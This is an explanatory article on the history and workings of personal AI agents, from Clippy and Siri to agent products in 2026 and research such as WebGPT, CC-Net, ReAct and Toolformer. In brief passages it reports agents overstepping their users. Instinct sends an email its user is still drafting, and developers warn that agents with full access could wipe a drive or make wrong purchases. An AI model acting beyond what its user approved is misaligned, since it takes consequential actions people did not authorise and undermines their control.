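# Early general-purpose AI agents for personal assistance: what they promised, how they worked and what stayed unsolved

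## What a personal agent is and what came before it

A personal agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for one person and has access to that person's data, accounts or devices. Typical tasks are booking a table, buying groceries, answering routine email and moving a meeting. Companies have tried to sell similar programs since at least the 1990s. Between 2020 and the end of 2024, researchers and companies began to build personal agents on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of text.

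The large language models of those years belong to a wider class called foundation models. Stanford researchers coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It could do a passable job on many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, given only a description in ordinary words.

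The word "agent" has long been used loosely. *Agents Are Not Enough* (Shah and White, 2024) applies it to any autonomous program that takes instructions or preferences from a user and does specific tasks on that user's behalf, with examples ranging from a thermostat to a self-driving car. A narrower definition is more useful for software built on language models: an agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. This cycle is called the action loop. An agent is personal mostly because of what it can access. *Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024) defines these agents by their deep integration with personal data, devices and services, and describes their purpose as relieving people of repetitive and cumbersome work.

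### One errand, three kinds of software

In February 2010, Dag Kittlaus, co-founder of a startup called Siri, asked an iPhone for a fancy French restaurant for two in San Francisco the following night (Boulton, 2010, *Siri Is a Serious Virtual Assistant for Your iPhone*). The request illustrates how a chatbot, a voice assistant and a personal agent differ.

A chatbot answers in text. It can suggest and compare French restaurants and draft a message to one of them, but the person still has to find out whether a table is free and book it. *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance*, from the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, gives a similar example from shopping. OpenAI's ChatGPT could plan a meal and turn it into a list for the grocery service Instacart, but the user then had to buy the items.

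A voice assistant matches a request to a function that someone has already programmed. In Kittlaus's demonstration, Siri passed the request to the booking service OpenTable, found a free table and left Kittlaus to confirm it with one click. When he repeated the request without giving the size of the party, Siri prompted him for the number and completed the booking. This worked because Siri's engineers had already connected OpenTable and specified what a booking needs. If the restaurant had taken reservations only through a form on its own website, Siri would have had no function to call.

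For a personal agent, the request starts a loop of actions. Suppose the agent can use the user's calendar and a web browser. It checks the calendar and finds a meeting that ends at seven. It then searches for restaurants. The first good one has a table only at half past six, so it tries another, which has a table at eight but takes bookings through its own site. The agent opens the page, fills in the form and either submits it or pauses for the user's approval. Then it reads the confirmation page and adds the dinner to the calendar. No programmer wrote this sequence in advance, and a different result at any step would have changed the steps after it.

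Many of these actions take the form of a tool call, a structured request from the model to another program. The search might look like this:

`find_tables(cuisine="French", city="San Francisco", people=2, after="19:00")`

The model produces only that line of text. Ordinary software around the model reads it, queries the booking service and adds the reply to the text the model uses for its next step.

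Li and colleagues sort assistants into five levels by how much of the work the software does. At level 1, the software follows exact steps set by a user or developer. At level 2, it fills in the steps of a fixed routine, such as looking up the weather in Beijing. Level 3 requires planning. To tell Alice about tomorrow's schedule, an agent has to work out where the schedule is and how to reach Alice, and change its plan if something fails. At level 4, it also offers help unasked, using what it has stored about the user. At level 5, it represents the user in complex affairs, for example by attending a meeting. A personal agent doing the restaurant errand would be at about level 3. Most commercial assistants before language models were at level 1.

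### Why earlier assistants stayed narrow

Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, is the predecessor people remember best, usually with irritation. It was one of the characters of the Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97 to help people with whatever they were trying to do.

The research behind it was much more careful than the product. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013, describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet that monitored mouse and keyboard actions and calculated how likely the user was to need help with each of about 40 problems. The team had first tested whether human experts could do this job. Experts in a separate room followed a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could infer users' goals but were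 typically unsure of them, and bad advice misled users, who took it seriously and began to try the features it mentioned. The experts then mistook this for a sign that they had guessed right.

The prototype also estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. It opened a small window only when this probability passed a threshold that the user could adjust. If the user ignored the window, it closed by itself with a brief apology.

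Little of this reached customers. The Office Assistant covered up to thousands of goals in each application, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the most recent actions, and used its probability model only when someone asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, his own account of the work, Horvitz attributes the unrequested tips to a separate and relatively simple set of rules, and recalls that the researchers had worried about the distraction. In 1998, Microsoft asked Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people relate to computers, to look at the problem. He writes in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that whenever someone typed "Dear", Clippy offered help with a letter, no matter how often that person had already refused.

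Siri avoided the guessing by waiting for a request. Its founders called it a "do engine" to set it apart from a search engine. According to *Siri*, a short history by SRI, the research institute where the technology began, SRI spun the company off in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and Siri became part of the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The original app worked with about 40 web services, and the founders planned to add many more. HuffPost reports that Apple instead disconnected most of the existing ones, and that iPhone users could not book a table through Siri until 2012. Industry insiders blamed Apple's size, saying that a partnership a startup could arrange quite simply now took lawyers and many meetings.

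Even the original Siri handled only certain kinds of requests. *Intelligent UI*, an essay on the website of Siri co-founder Tom Gruber, describes speech recognition for requests in a "large but bounded set of domains". Within those domains, the software picked the action that best fitted the request.

*Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, Amazon's guide for developers working with its voice assistant Alexa, uses the example of planning a trip. The developer defines an "intent" named PlanMyTrip and writes out phrases that people are likely to say when they want it. The parts that vary become "slots", as in "I want to travel from {fromCity} to {toCity} {travelDate}". When a user says something close to one of the phrases, Alexa fills the slots and passes them to the developer's code, which carries out the request. If no developer anticipated a request, there is no code to handle it.

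Apple set tighter limits when it opened Siri to other companies' apps. The programming publisher Packt lists twelve permitted categories, including messaging, payments, workouts and ride booking. Restaurant reservations are also on the list, but according to Apple's reference page, *INBookRestaurantReservationIntent*, the booking function works only in Maps. The function has fixed fields for the restaurant, time, party size, guest, special offer and any special requests. It runs only after the user has chosen a time from a list, when most of the errand is already done.

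Li and colleagues credit functions written in advance with reliability and accuracy, because a programmer has fixed every step. But each new task needs its own template, and most apps ended up supporting a few elementary tasks or none.

Google Duplex shows how well a narrow system could work. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) describes a system that telephones a restaurant or hair salon and makes a booking with whoever answers. It had to cope with interruptions, background noise and phrases such as "OK for 4", which can mean four people or four o'clock. Google's engineers managed this by restricting Duplex to a few kinds of call and training it deeply on each. When it detected that it could not finish a call alone, it signalled a human operator. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* later reported more than a million bookings, though Duplex still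 could not hold a general conversation.

Other researchers tried to get software to learn tasks, so that nobody would have to program each one. One method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they lead to success, and becomes more likely to repeat them. Progress is hard to judge without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method used to compare different systems. MiniWoB, an early benchmark for web tasks, consists of toy websites on which an agent has to click and type to reach a goal.

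Real apps and websites were much harder. Li and colleagues estimate that a typical task on a graphical interface takes 5 to 10 steps, with 10 to 100 possible actions at each step. That gives between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and a program rewarded only for finishing the task may almost never find one that works. Someone also has to define a suitable reward for every new task, which brought back much of the labour of writing templates in another form.

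### What language models changed

With a language model, users no longer had to stay close to phrases a developer had anticipated. They could ask for a quiet French restaurant near the theatre that would suit a mother who doesn't eat fish. A booking template had no slot for "quiet", but a language model could turn the whole request into search terms, read the reviews that came back and compare them with the request.

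It can also draw on general knowledge. The text these models train on contains a great deal about restaurants, calendars, theatres and web forms, so a model can often fill in a step that nobody has spelled out, such as allowing for the length of the play. Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, said in an interview for Foundation Capital's *The Future of Generative AI Agents* that language models are extremely good at predicting the next moment from a description of the current one. Designers of earlier agents mostly had to write each behaviour by hand.

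Chatbots could become agents because many actions on a computer are themselves text. A model that writes sentences can also learn to write search queries, code and requests to a payment service. Developers could then describe a new tool to the model in words instead of listing every phrase that should trigger it. Some developers also built models that read a screen and operate its buttons and menus. Policy Horizons Canada points out that such models can use apps whose makers have done nothing to support agents.

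Products changed more slowly than research did. Li and colleagues found that most commercial assistants with a language model were still simple combinations of an old assistant and a new chat window. Developers also still declare functions in advance. *App schema domains*, part of Apple's 2026 documentation, describes how they declare that an app can perform an action, such as creating an email draft, so that Apple's system can invoke it.

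### The early foundation-model period

The years from GPT-3 to the end of 2024 are the early foundation-model period. These events mark it out:

- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3.
- August 2021: Stanford researchers introduce the term "foundation model".
- September 2022: the startup Adept demonstrates ACT-1, a model that carries out typed requests by operating a web browser.
- October 2022: the company Generally Intelligent releases Avalon, a benchmark set in simulated worlds.
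- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- April 2023: Park and colleagues publish their work on "generative agents", simulated people who live in a small virtual town.
- June 2023: OpenAI gives developers "function calling", a standard way for its models to write tool calls.
- April 2024: Apple researchers describe Ferret-UI, a model that interprets what is on a phone's screen.
- October 2024: Anthropic releases a test version of "computer use", which lets its model Claude work a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

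This list includes Avalon and the generative agents, although neither was an assistant. Park told Foundation Capital that agent researchers were splitting into two communities, one interested in tools and the other in simulation. Simulation-first research builds a simulation before a useful assistant. It can mean training agents in simulated worlds, where they practise skills that their designers hope will carry over to new situations, or simulating people to try to reproduce how they behave and deal with one another.

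## The case for agents that act on a user's behalf

People who were building or funding personal agents made most of the public case for them. The three fullest statements of that case were Adept's launch of ACT-1 in September 2022, a funding announcement by the startup Imbue in September 2023, and a November 2023 blog post by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Together they claimed that one interface would replace most software, that people would get back the time they spent operating it, and that the help would fit the particular person. Each claim could turn out true without the others. For example, an agent might operate every program on a computer but need so much supervision that it saved no time.

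### One interface for all software

Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) defines general intelligence as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer. The company therefore planned to train a foundation model to use every existing software tool and web app. Shops, banks and calendars already had interfaces made for people. Unlike Siri, a model that could use those interfaces would not need anyone to build a connection to each service first.

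The definition is narrower than the name suggests, since it leaves out everything people do away from a computer. It also sets no standard for how often the system has to succeed.

Adept's other premise was that describing a result takes less effort than producing it. In one demonstration, a single typed sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a database that companies use to keep track of customers. Adept then made four predictions for "a few years from now":

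- People will mostly use natural language to deal with computers, and graphical interfaces will seem as archaic as landline phones.
- Beginners will be able to do what expert users do, without training.
- Manuals and lists of frequently asked questions will be for models, not for people.
- AI "teammates" will speed up breakthroughs in every field, including drug design and engineering.

In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates predicted that within five years people would no longer need different apps for different tasks. He expected agents to replace search sites, many online shops, word processors and spreadsheets. He called this the biggest revolution in computing since people went from typing commands to tapping on icons.

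The premise about effort holds best when people know exactly what they want. People buying a sofa often don't know until they have looked at many sofas, which is quicker with a page of pictures than in a conversation. Icons and menus had replaced typed commands partly because people could see the available options without knowing what to ask for.

### Time returned to the user

Imbue, which was called Generally Intelligent when it released the Avalon benchmark, changed its name when it raised $200 million from investors. It argued that people spend so much time at their screens because computers need to be "micromanaged" and get very little done when nobody is in front of them. An agent that understood a goal and worked on it in the background would, it said, leave people free to make art, do science, understand each other better or just enjoy life.

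In the same announcement, the company conceded that current systems were very limited even at simple tasks and named reasoning as the main obstacle. Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, had given an example that July in a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management. To schedule a meeting with important clients, an agent has to collect everyone's preferences, resolve the conflicts and be tactful throughout.

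Whether an agent saves time depends on more than whether it can do the task. The user also has to explain the task, check the result and put right whatever went wrong. Suppose an errand takes 20 minutes by hand, two minutes to explain and three to check, and that each failure costs half an hour. The agent saves time on average if

2 + 3 + 30*p* < 20,

where *p* is the probability of failure. It can therefore fail almost half the time and still be worth using. But if a failure costs five hours, as a flight booked for the wrong day easily might, the 30 becomes 300 and the agent has to fail less than one time in twenty.

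By that measure, the agents of 2023 were a poor choice for anything important. Eight developers told Reuters that their agents often froze or suggested something that made no sense. They also said that an agent with full access to a computer or to payment details could wipe the drive or buy the wrong thing. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, compared the supervision agents needed to a mother watching her baby. He had chosen instead to offer a product that worked under a person's supervision.

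### Help fitted to the person

Gates cared most about this claim. He distinguished agents from what he called bots, which work in only one app, act only when asked and keep no memory of the user between uses. By his definition, Clippy was a bot. A travel bot finds hotels within a budget, whereas an agent would take into account whether its user likes to return to the same place or always tries somewhere new. If a friend had just had surgery, the agent would offer to send flowers. If its user wanted to see an old college roommate, it would arrange a time with the roommate's agent, then mention just before the meeting that the roommate's eldest child had started college.

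Some people already paid other people for this kind of help. Gates thought the most exciting effect of agents would be to bring services such as private tutoring, therapy and the work of an executive's assistant to people who could not afford them. This is probably the best argument in the three statements, because it starts from services that people value enough to pay for.

A drawback is that the better an agent suits its user, the more it has to know about them. The agent Gates described would, with permission, follow its user's online activity and physical location, and learn about their relationships, hobbies and schedules. Gates acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to store such knowledge, and that agents had no standard way to communicate with one another. He also asked what information an agent should withhold. For example, if a man's agent asks a friend's agent about meeting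 up, the friend's agent should not reply that she is seeing other friends on Tuesday and doesn't want to include him.

### Who stood to gain

Gates's post mentions his investment in Likewise, a company that recommends films and books, but not his investment in Inflection AI, a startup developing a personal assistant. VentureBeat pointed out the omission the next day, noting that Gates had joined Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a $1.3 billion investment in Inflection in June 2023. He had described the stakes more bluntly at an investors' event in May 2023, saying that "whoever wins the personal agent, that's the big thing", because its users would never go to a search site or to Amazon again.

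Other forecasters had similar interests. According to Taylor's *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant* (2023), Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said in September 2023 that everybody would have an AI assistant within five years. Adept had raised $415 million by July 2023. A funding round valued Imbue at more than $1 billion, and its backers included Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on, and later Amazon's Alexa Fund.

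This doesn't make the predictions wrong. People who believe in a technology tend to put money into it, and Gates had written about agents as early as 1995. But the predictions also served to attract investors, staff and customers, and developers gave more modest forecasts when reporters asked for specifics. Qiu and four others told Reuters they expected that within a year agents could reliably complete tasks of several steps, but only in narrow areas such as coding and marketing. Imbue began with coding agents for its own staff and did not plan to sell them.

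### What became of the early companies and devices

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, who led Inflection, and most of the company's staff. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology. These events are weak evidence of whether people wanted a personal agent, because neither company had sold one to the public. Inflection's only consumer product was Pi, a friendly chatbot that VentureBeat judged still far from the agent Gates had in mind.

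Two devices that promised to act on a user's behalf reached buyers in spring 2024. Humane's AI Pin, which cost $699 plus a monthly subscription, clipped to the wearer's clothes, took spoken requests and could project text onto the palm of a hand. The Rabbit R1 was a $199 orange handheld whose maker said that a "large action model" would operate apps for the user. Reviewers found both slow and unreliable. At launch the R1 worked with only four outside services, among them Uber and Spotify, so its owners ran into the same limit as Siri's users had. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025. At the end of that month, the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers and nearly all their functions stopped working. Rabbit was still updating the R1's software in 2025.

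Gates listed pins and pendants among the forms an agent might take, though he expected earbuds to be the first breakthrough. The agents that spread in 2026 needed no new hardware, because people reached them through the phones and messaging apps they already had.

### The predictions in late 2026

In 2023, ChatGPT could plan a meal, but the user had to buy the ingredients. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four" as an example request for a new version with its own computer. Three later products come closer to what Gates described.

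OpenClaw is free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, relies on an outside language model such as Claude, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and handed the project to a non-profit foundation. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that his next mission was to build an agent that "even my mum can use".

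Instinct, a personal AI assistant from a startup founded in 2025, has its own phone line and computer. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, lists groceries, forgotten subscriptions, doctor's appointments and disputed bills among its tasks. The assistant was still in early access when the startup raised the $1 billion in September 2026.

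OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot works on its own cloud computer, which its owner can view at any time, and can access more than 4,000 apps. When a dot has nothing to do, it looks for ways to help, and during that time it can read its owner's apps but not change them. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

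Four years after Adept's first prediction, people can run a good deal of software by sending a message, and some do, but graphical interfaces have not begun to look archaic. OpenAI built another one to help people supervise its agent. When it extended dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan in December 2026, it also redesigned the ChatGPT app, as Ortiz (2026) describes in *Dots opens up*, with a tab for dots and a view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing.

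The apps haven't gone away either. A dot connected to 4,000 apps still depends on them, even if its owner opens fewer of them. In 2025, Gates described the change as unfinished. He noted in GeekWire's *Bill Gates on Microsoft at 50 and the next big opportunities* that people still had to look in separate places for their texts, emails and Instagram messages, and added, "We're finally changing that."

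Adept was closer to right about beginners. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, technology journalist Sanuj Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct to make an interactive wedding invitation that would open in a browser, after no vendor he contacted could make one within his budget. OpenClaw's foundation likewise reports that many of its users had never written code before. Expertise still matters, though. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line, the text-only way of controlling a computer.

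Models now have manuals too, such as OpenClaw's "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. These exist alongside manuals for people, which is a smaller change than Adept predicted. As for breakthroughs, the foundation says chip-design and engineering companies, including Siemens and Synopsys, are building AI engineers on a version of OpenClaw and cutting weeks of verification and simulation work to hours.

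Agents such as dots and Instinct keep working when nobody is at the screen, so Imbue's complaint that little gets done then no longer holds. It is harder to tell whether they give people time back. Bhatia had Instinct claim missing points from airlines, deal with customer support and collect insurance quotes. He thought he would otherwise have spent time on these jobs or, more likely, kept putting them off. Doing a job the user would never have got round to is useful, but it doesn't free any time. Agents also need supervision. Instinct once sent an email that Bhatia was still drafting, and he has since told it always to ask first. OpenAI advises people to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

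Agents have made the most progress on personal fit. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples much like those in Gates's post. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might find that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves. Instinct can also make plans with the assistants of trusted friends, much as in Gates's story of the college roommate, although Dotson describes this only between Instincts.

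Gates's five years run until November 2028, so it is too early to judge his prediction, and the verdict will also depend on which version is judged. He wrote that "in the near future" anyone online would be *able* to have such an assistant. The headline on Taylor's article turned this into a forecast that everyone would have one within five years, which is much closer to what Suleyman said and far harder to achieve.

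Computing power has been one limit on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots went first to subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan partly because they use so much computing power, and The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported that Instinct was seeking more. Gates expected competition to make agents very cheap, but he also thought people would pay for most of them, which would give companies a reason to serve users rather than advertisers. Instinct is free so far. Its founder, Noah Shinn, has told reporters that he does not want to charge users at all, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), and the company has disclosed no revenue.

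### Whether people wanted the help

The most serious doubt in 2023 was whether people wanted such agents. Gates attributed this doubt to unnamed critics, who said software companies had offered this kind of help before and users "didn't exactly embrace" it. He answered that agents would be dramatically better. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also thought earlier products weren't good enough, and called voice assistants, including his own company's, "dumb as a rock".

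That answer works only if people turned down the earlier assistants because the assistants worked badly. People may instead have had little need for one. Executives have assistants because they have a great many meetings, trips and letters. Most people have fewer errands and partly enjoy some of them, such as choosing a holiday or a present, so even a flawless agent might have little to do for them. Nobody could settle this in 2023, because no agent worked well enough for people to turn it down for reasons other than quality.

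Many people were curious about these agents in 2026. Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch, although it was invitation-only. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 500,000 users in its first week and over 250,000 a day, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an automated summary of a news report. OpenClaw's foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" a week. That would be more than 230 million a year, so "claws" are almost certainly not individual users. They may be downloads.

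None of these numbers shows how many people kept using an agent after the novelty wore off, or what they used it for. Instinct and most of Muse were free to try. Instinct's first invitations also circulated among networks of venture capitalists, who closely resemble the busy executive in the old argument.

Accounts by individual users are more informative, though the most detailed ones come from technology journalists. Ortiz had been sceptical because she rarely found a way to use an agent that truly helped her. She changed her mind after she set up a dot without giving it a task and it began to send her observations that, she writes, "honestly amazed" her. If her experience is common, demand seemed low partly because it took effort to think of something to delegate. A dot that looks for its own work removes that effort, although Clippy's designers had also hoped to help people who hadn't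 asked.

Bhatia had avoided agents because he was tired of AI. The tasks he eventually handed over were mostly searching, waiting and chasing companies. Instinct tracked flight prices, summarised his inbox each morning and shortlisted places to stay for his bachelor trip. Hardly anyone enjoys these chores, and people without an executive's schedule have them too.

Gates himself had also raised the concern that a friend might care less about birthday flowers if she knew an agent had remembered the date and placed the order. The closest case in Bhatia's month was the wedding invitation, where Instinct took the place of a designer he couldn't afford.

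## How a language model was made to take actions

The restaurant errand described earlier depends on ordinary software around the language model, which carries out the actions the model writes and reports the results back. That software can be a fairly short program. In outline:

```
history = [list of permitted actions, goal]

repeat up to max_steps times:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "finish":
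        return the answer
    result = execute(action)
    history = history + [thought, action, result]

return "stopped at the step limit"
```

On each pass, the model reads the history and writes a thought, usually a sentence or two about what to do next, followed by an action. The program executes the action and adds the result to the history. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the program reaches the step limit.

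The history is the model's only memory of the run. It grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Developers therefore have to shorten long histories, and the model can't use anything they cut.

### A house in Houston

One of Adept's launch videos for ACT-1 showed the model using a property website. According to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*, the request was for a home in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of up to $600,000. Adept's launch post contains no log of the steps, so the table below is a reconstruction with invented search results. The post doesn't mention whether ACT-1 wrote any thoughts, so those in the table follow the style of later agents.

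| Step | What the model receives | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with a search box | Start with the city. | Type "Houston, TX" and press Enter |
| 2 | 9,200 listings, with filters for price, type and bedrooms | The budget is an upper limit. | Set the maximum price to $600,000 |
| 3 | 7,100 listings, including flats and building plots | The family needs a house. | Choose "Houses" |
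| 4 | 4,900 houses, some with one bedroom | Four people probably need three bedrooms. | Choose "3 or more bedrooms" |
| 5 | 5,300 houses, and the price box is empty | The site has dropped the price limit. | Set the maximum price to $600,000 again |
| 6 | 3,800 houses that meet every condition | The user asked to find a house, not to contact a seller. | Finish and show the list |

A fixed script would have gone wrong at step 5 and shown the family houses it couldn't afford. The loop catches the problem because the model receives the page again after each action. Step 4 is a guess based on general knowledge, since the user didn't mention bedrooms. Step 6 is another guess, because a list of 3,800 houses may not be what the user meant by finding one.

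### Learning from demonstrations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a small set of text commands. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage and stop. GPT-3 could not use these commands when OpenAI released it, partly because they were not in its training data, so OpenAI had people demonstrate them. At each step, the model received a new written summary of the situation instead of the full history. In the tests, it could take at most 100 actions before it had to write an answer from the passages it had quoted.

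The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same commands and trained GPT-3 to predict what the person did next, a method called imitation learning. People then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.

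The researchers tried two ways of using the reward model, either training WebGPT with reinforcement learning or having it produce 64 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. The second worked better. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

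These were strong results for 2021, but WebGPT could only read web pages. It had no command for filling in a form, so it could not have booked a table at a restaurant it found.

*A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) describes CC-Net, a DeepMind agent that acted by moving a mouse and pressing keys. The researchers trained it on MiniWoB++, an extension of the MiniWoB benchmark with 104 tasks that range from pressing a button to booking a flight on a toy website. CC-Net received a small screenshot and the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the text, buttons and boxes on a page. It had a basic vocabulary of 370 words and was not a pre-trained language model.

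The researchers paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work. They then trained CC-Net by imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time, using rewards from a small program that checked whether each task was done. Its average score matched that of the human participants. Either method alone did much worse, and adding imitation to reinforcement learning made no significant difference when only a thousandth of the demonstrations were used. In the flight-booking task, for example, which had more than 1.9 billion possible variations, trial and error alone would hardly ever earn a reward. The demonstrations got CC-Net close enough to success to learn from the rewards.

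CC-Net reached human-level performance only on toy websites, with instructions in scripted language and a supplied list of the text to type. Even there, it failed completely at two tasks. One was to find and delete a file by typing commands, which many people also had to learn how to do. The other was to repeat a sequence of flashing buttons, but the agent looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a flash. The bigger obstacle to building a personal agent this way was the amount of data needed. Training used an average of about 23,000 demonstrations per task, too many to collect for every task on the real web.

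Adept intended ACT-1 to work on real websites and connected it to the Chrome browser through an extension. The extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of a page, designed to work across different sites. The model then chose among the interface elements on the page and clicked, typed or scrolled. The Decoder reports that in other demonstrations ACT-1 found a refrigerator for under $1,000 on the classified-ads site Craigslist and contacted the seller through Gmail, and that it corrected a faulty Excel column after the user typed a hint.

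These demonstrations covered far more realistic software than MiniWoB++, but they are hard to interpret. Adept chose the videos and sped them up, and its launch post gave no training data, success rates or failures. The videos are evidence that ACT-1 could do these tasks at least once.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Larger language models could pick up a format without further training, from a few examples in the prompt (the text a model receives before it writes). *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used this to get a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The thoughts in the pseudocode come from that paper.

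In ReAct's notation, an agent at step *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*), the observations and actions so far, and a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), which gives the probability of each next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is language. An action from *L*, called a thought, has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context and so influences what the model does next. The model might use a thought to split a goal into parts, note that a search has failed or keep track of which rooms it has searched.

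The researchers gave Google's PaLM model between one and six worked examples, depending on the task. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent must find and use household objects, and on WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real products. They also tested the model with the thoughts removed from the examples.

| Method | ALFWorld, tasks completed | WebShop, correct purchases |
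|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40% |
| Same examples without thoughts | 45% | 30% |
| Agent trained by imitation | 37% | 29% |
| Human experts | not given | 60% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several prompts or runs. ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts, still well ahead of the imitation agent. That agent had learned from about 100,000 demonstrations for each type of task, whereas ReAct used two in its prompt.

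Adding actions to thoughts did not always improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning from memory. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues examined, invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and none when it used ReAct to search Wikipedia. Of the ReAct failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, including a pattern in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

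Researchers also disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and concluded that the gains came from how closely the examples resembled the task, rather than from mixing reasoning with action or from what the thoughts contained. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. The difference in the table still holds, since both versions of the prompt used the same examples, but the finding suggests caution about new errands. ALFWorld has six types of task, and the prompts contained examples of the right type, whereas someone who asks an agent to dispute a parking fine won't have a worked example to give it.

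Toolformer, from Meta, needed only a few examples for each tool because the model produced the rest of its training data itself. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave the GPT-J model five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The model went through ordinary web text and inserted tool calls wherever they might help. Software ran the calls, and the researchers kept only those for which

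*L*<sup>−</sup> − *L*<sup>+</sup> ≥ τ.

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the words that come next. *L*<sup>+</sup> is its value when the model sees the call and the result. *L*<sup>−</sup> is the lower of its values with no call and with a call but no result. The difference measures how much the result helped, and τ is the minimum improvement needed to keep the call. For example, in the text "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" makes that number much easier to predict, so the call stays. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the calls that were kept.

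On one set of arithmetic problems, Toolformer scored 40.4, against 14.0 for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. GPT-3 did much better on general-knowledge questions, which Schick and colleagues attribute partly to Toolformer's simple search engine and partly to its inability to rephrase a failed search. They allowed only one tool call per input to prevent the model from calling tools endlessly without answering. Because the model had generated each call separately, it also had no examples of one tool's result being used as another's input, so it couldn't check the date and then look up who was playing for a football club on that date. Toolformer learned when a tool would help, but it had no action loop, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

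In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) returned to MiniWoB++ with the models behind ChatGPT and two or three demonstrations per task. Their agent read each page as HTML, the code that defines it. The model first wrote a plan, checked it for problems and rewrote it. At each step it proposed an action and revised it to suit the page, so that "click on the email from Bob" became a click on one particular heading. It then corrected the action's wording until the program could execute it.

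The agent beat every earlier system except the full version of CC-Net, although Kim and colleagues call their agent the state of the art in the abstract. They argue that the full version isn't a fair comparison because it could choose the text to type from a list. Their agent was 6% ahead of CC-Net without the list. By their count, it used about 11,000 times fewer demonstrations than CC-Net, but this excludes the enormous amount of text used to train the language model. However, OpenAI had already paid for that training, and the same training was used for every task.

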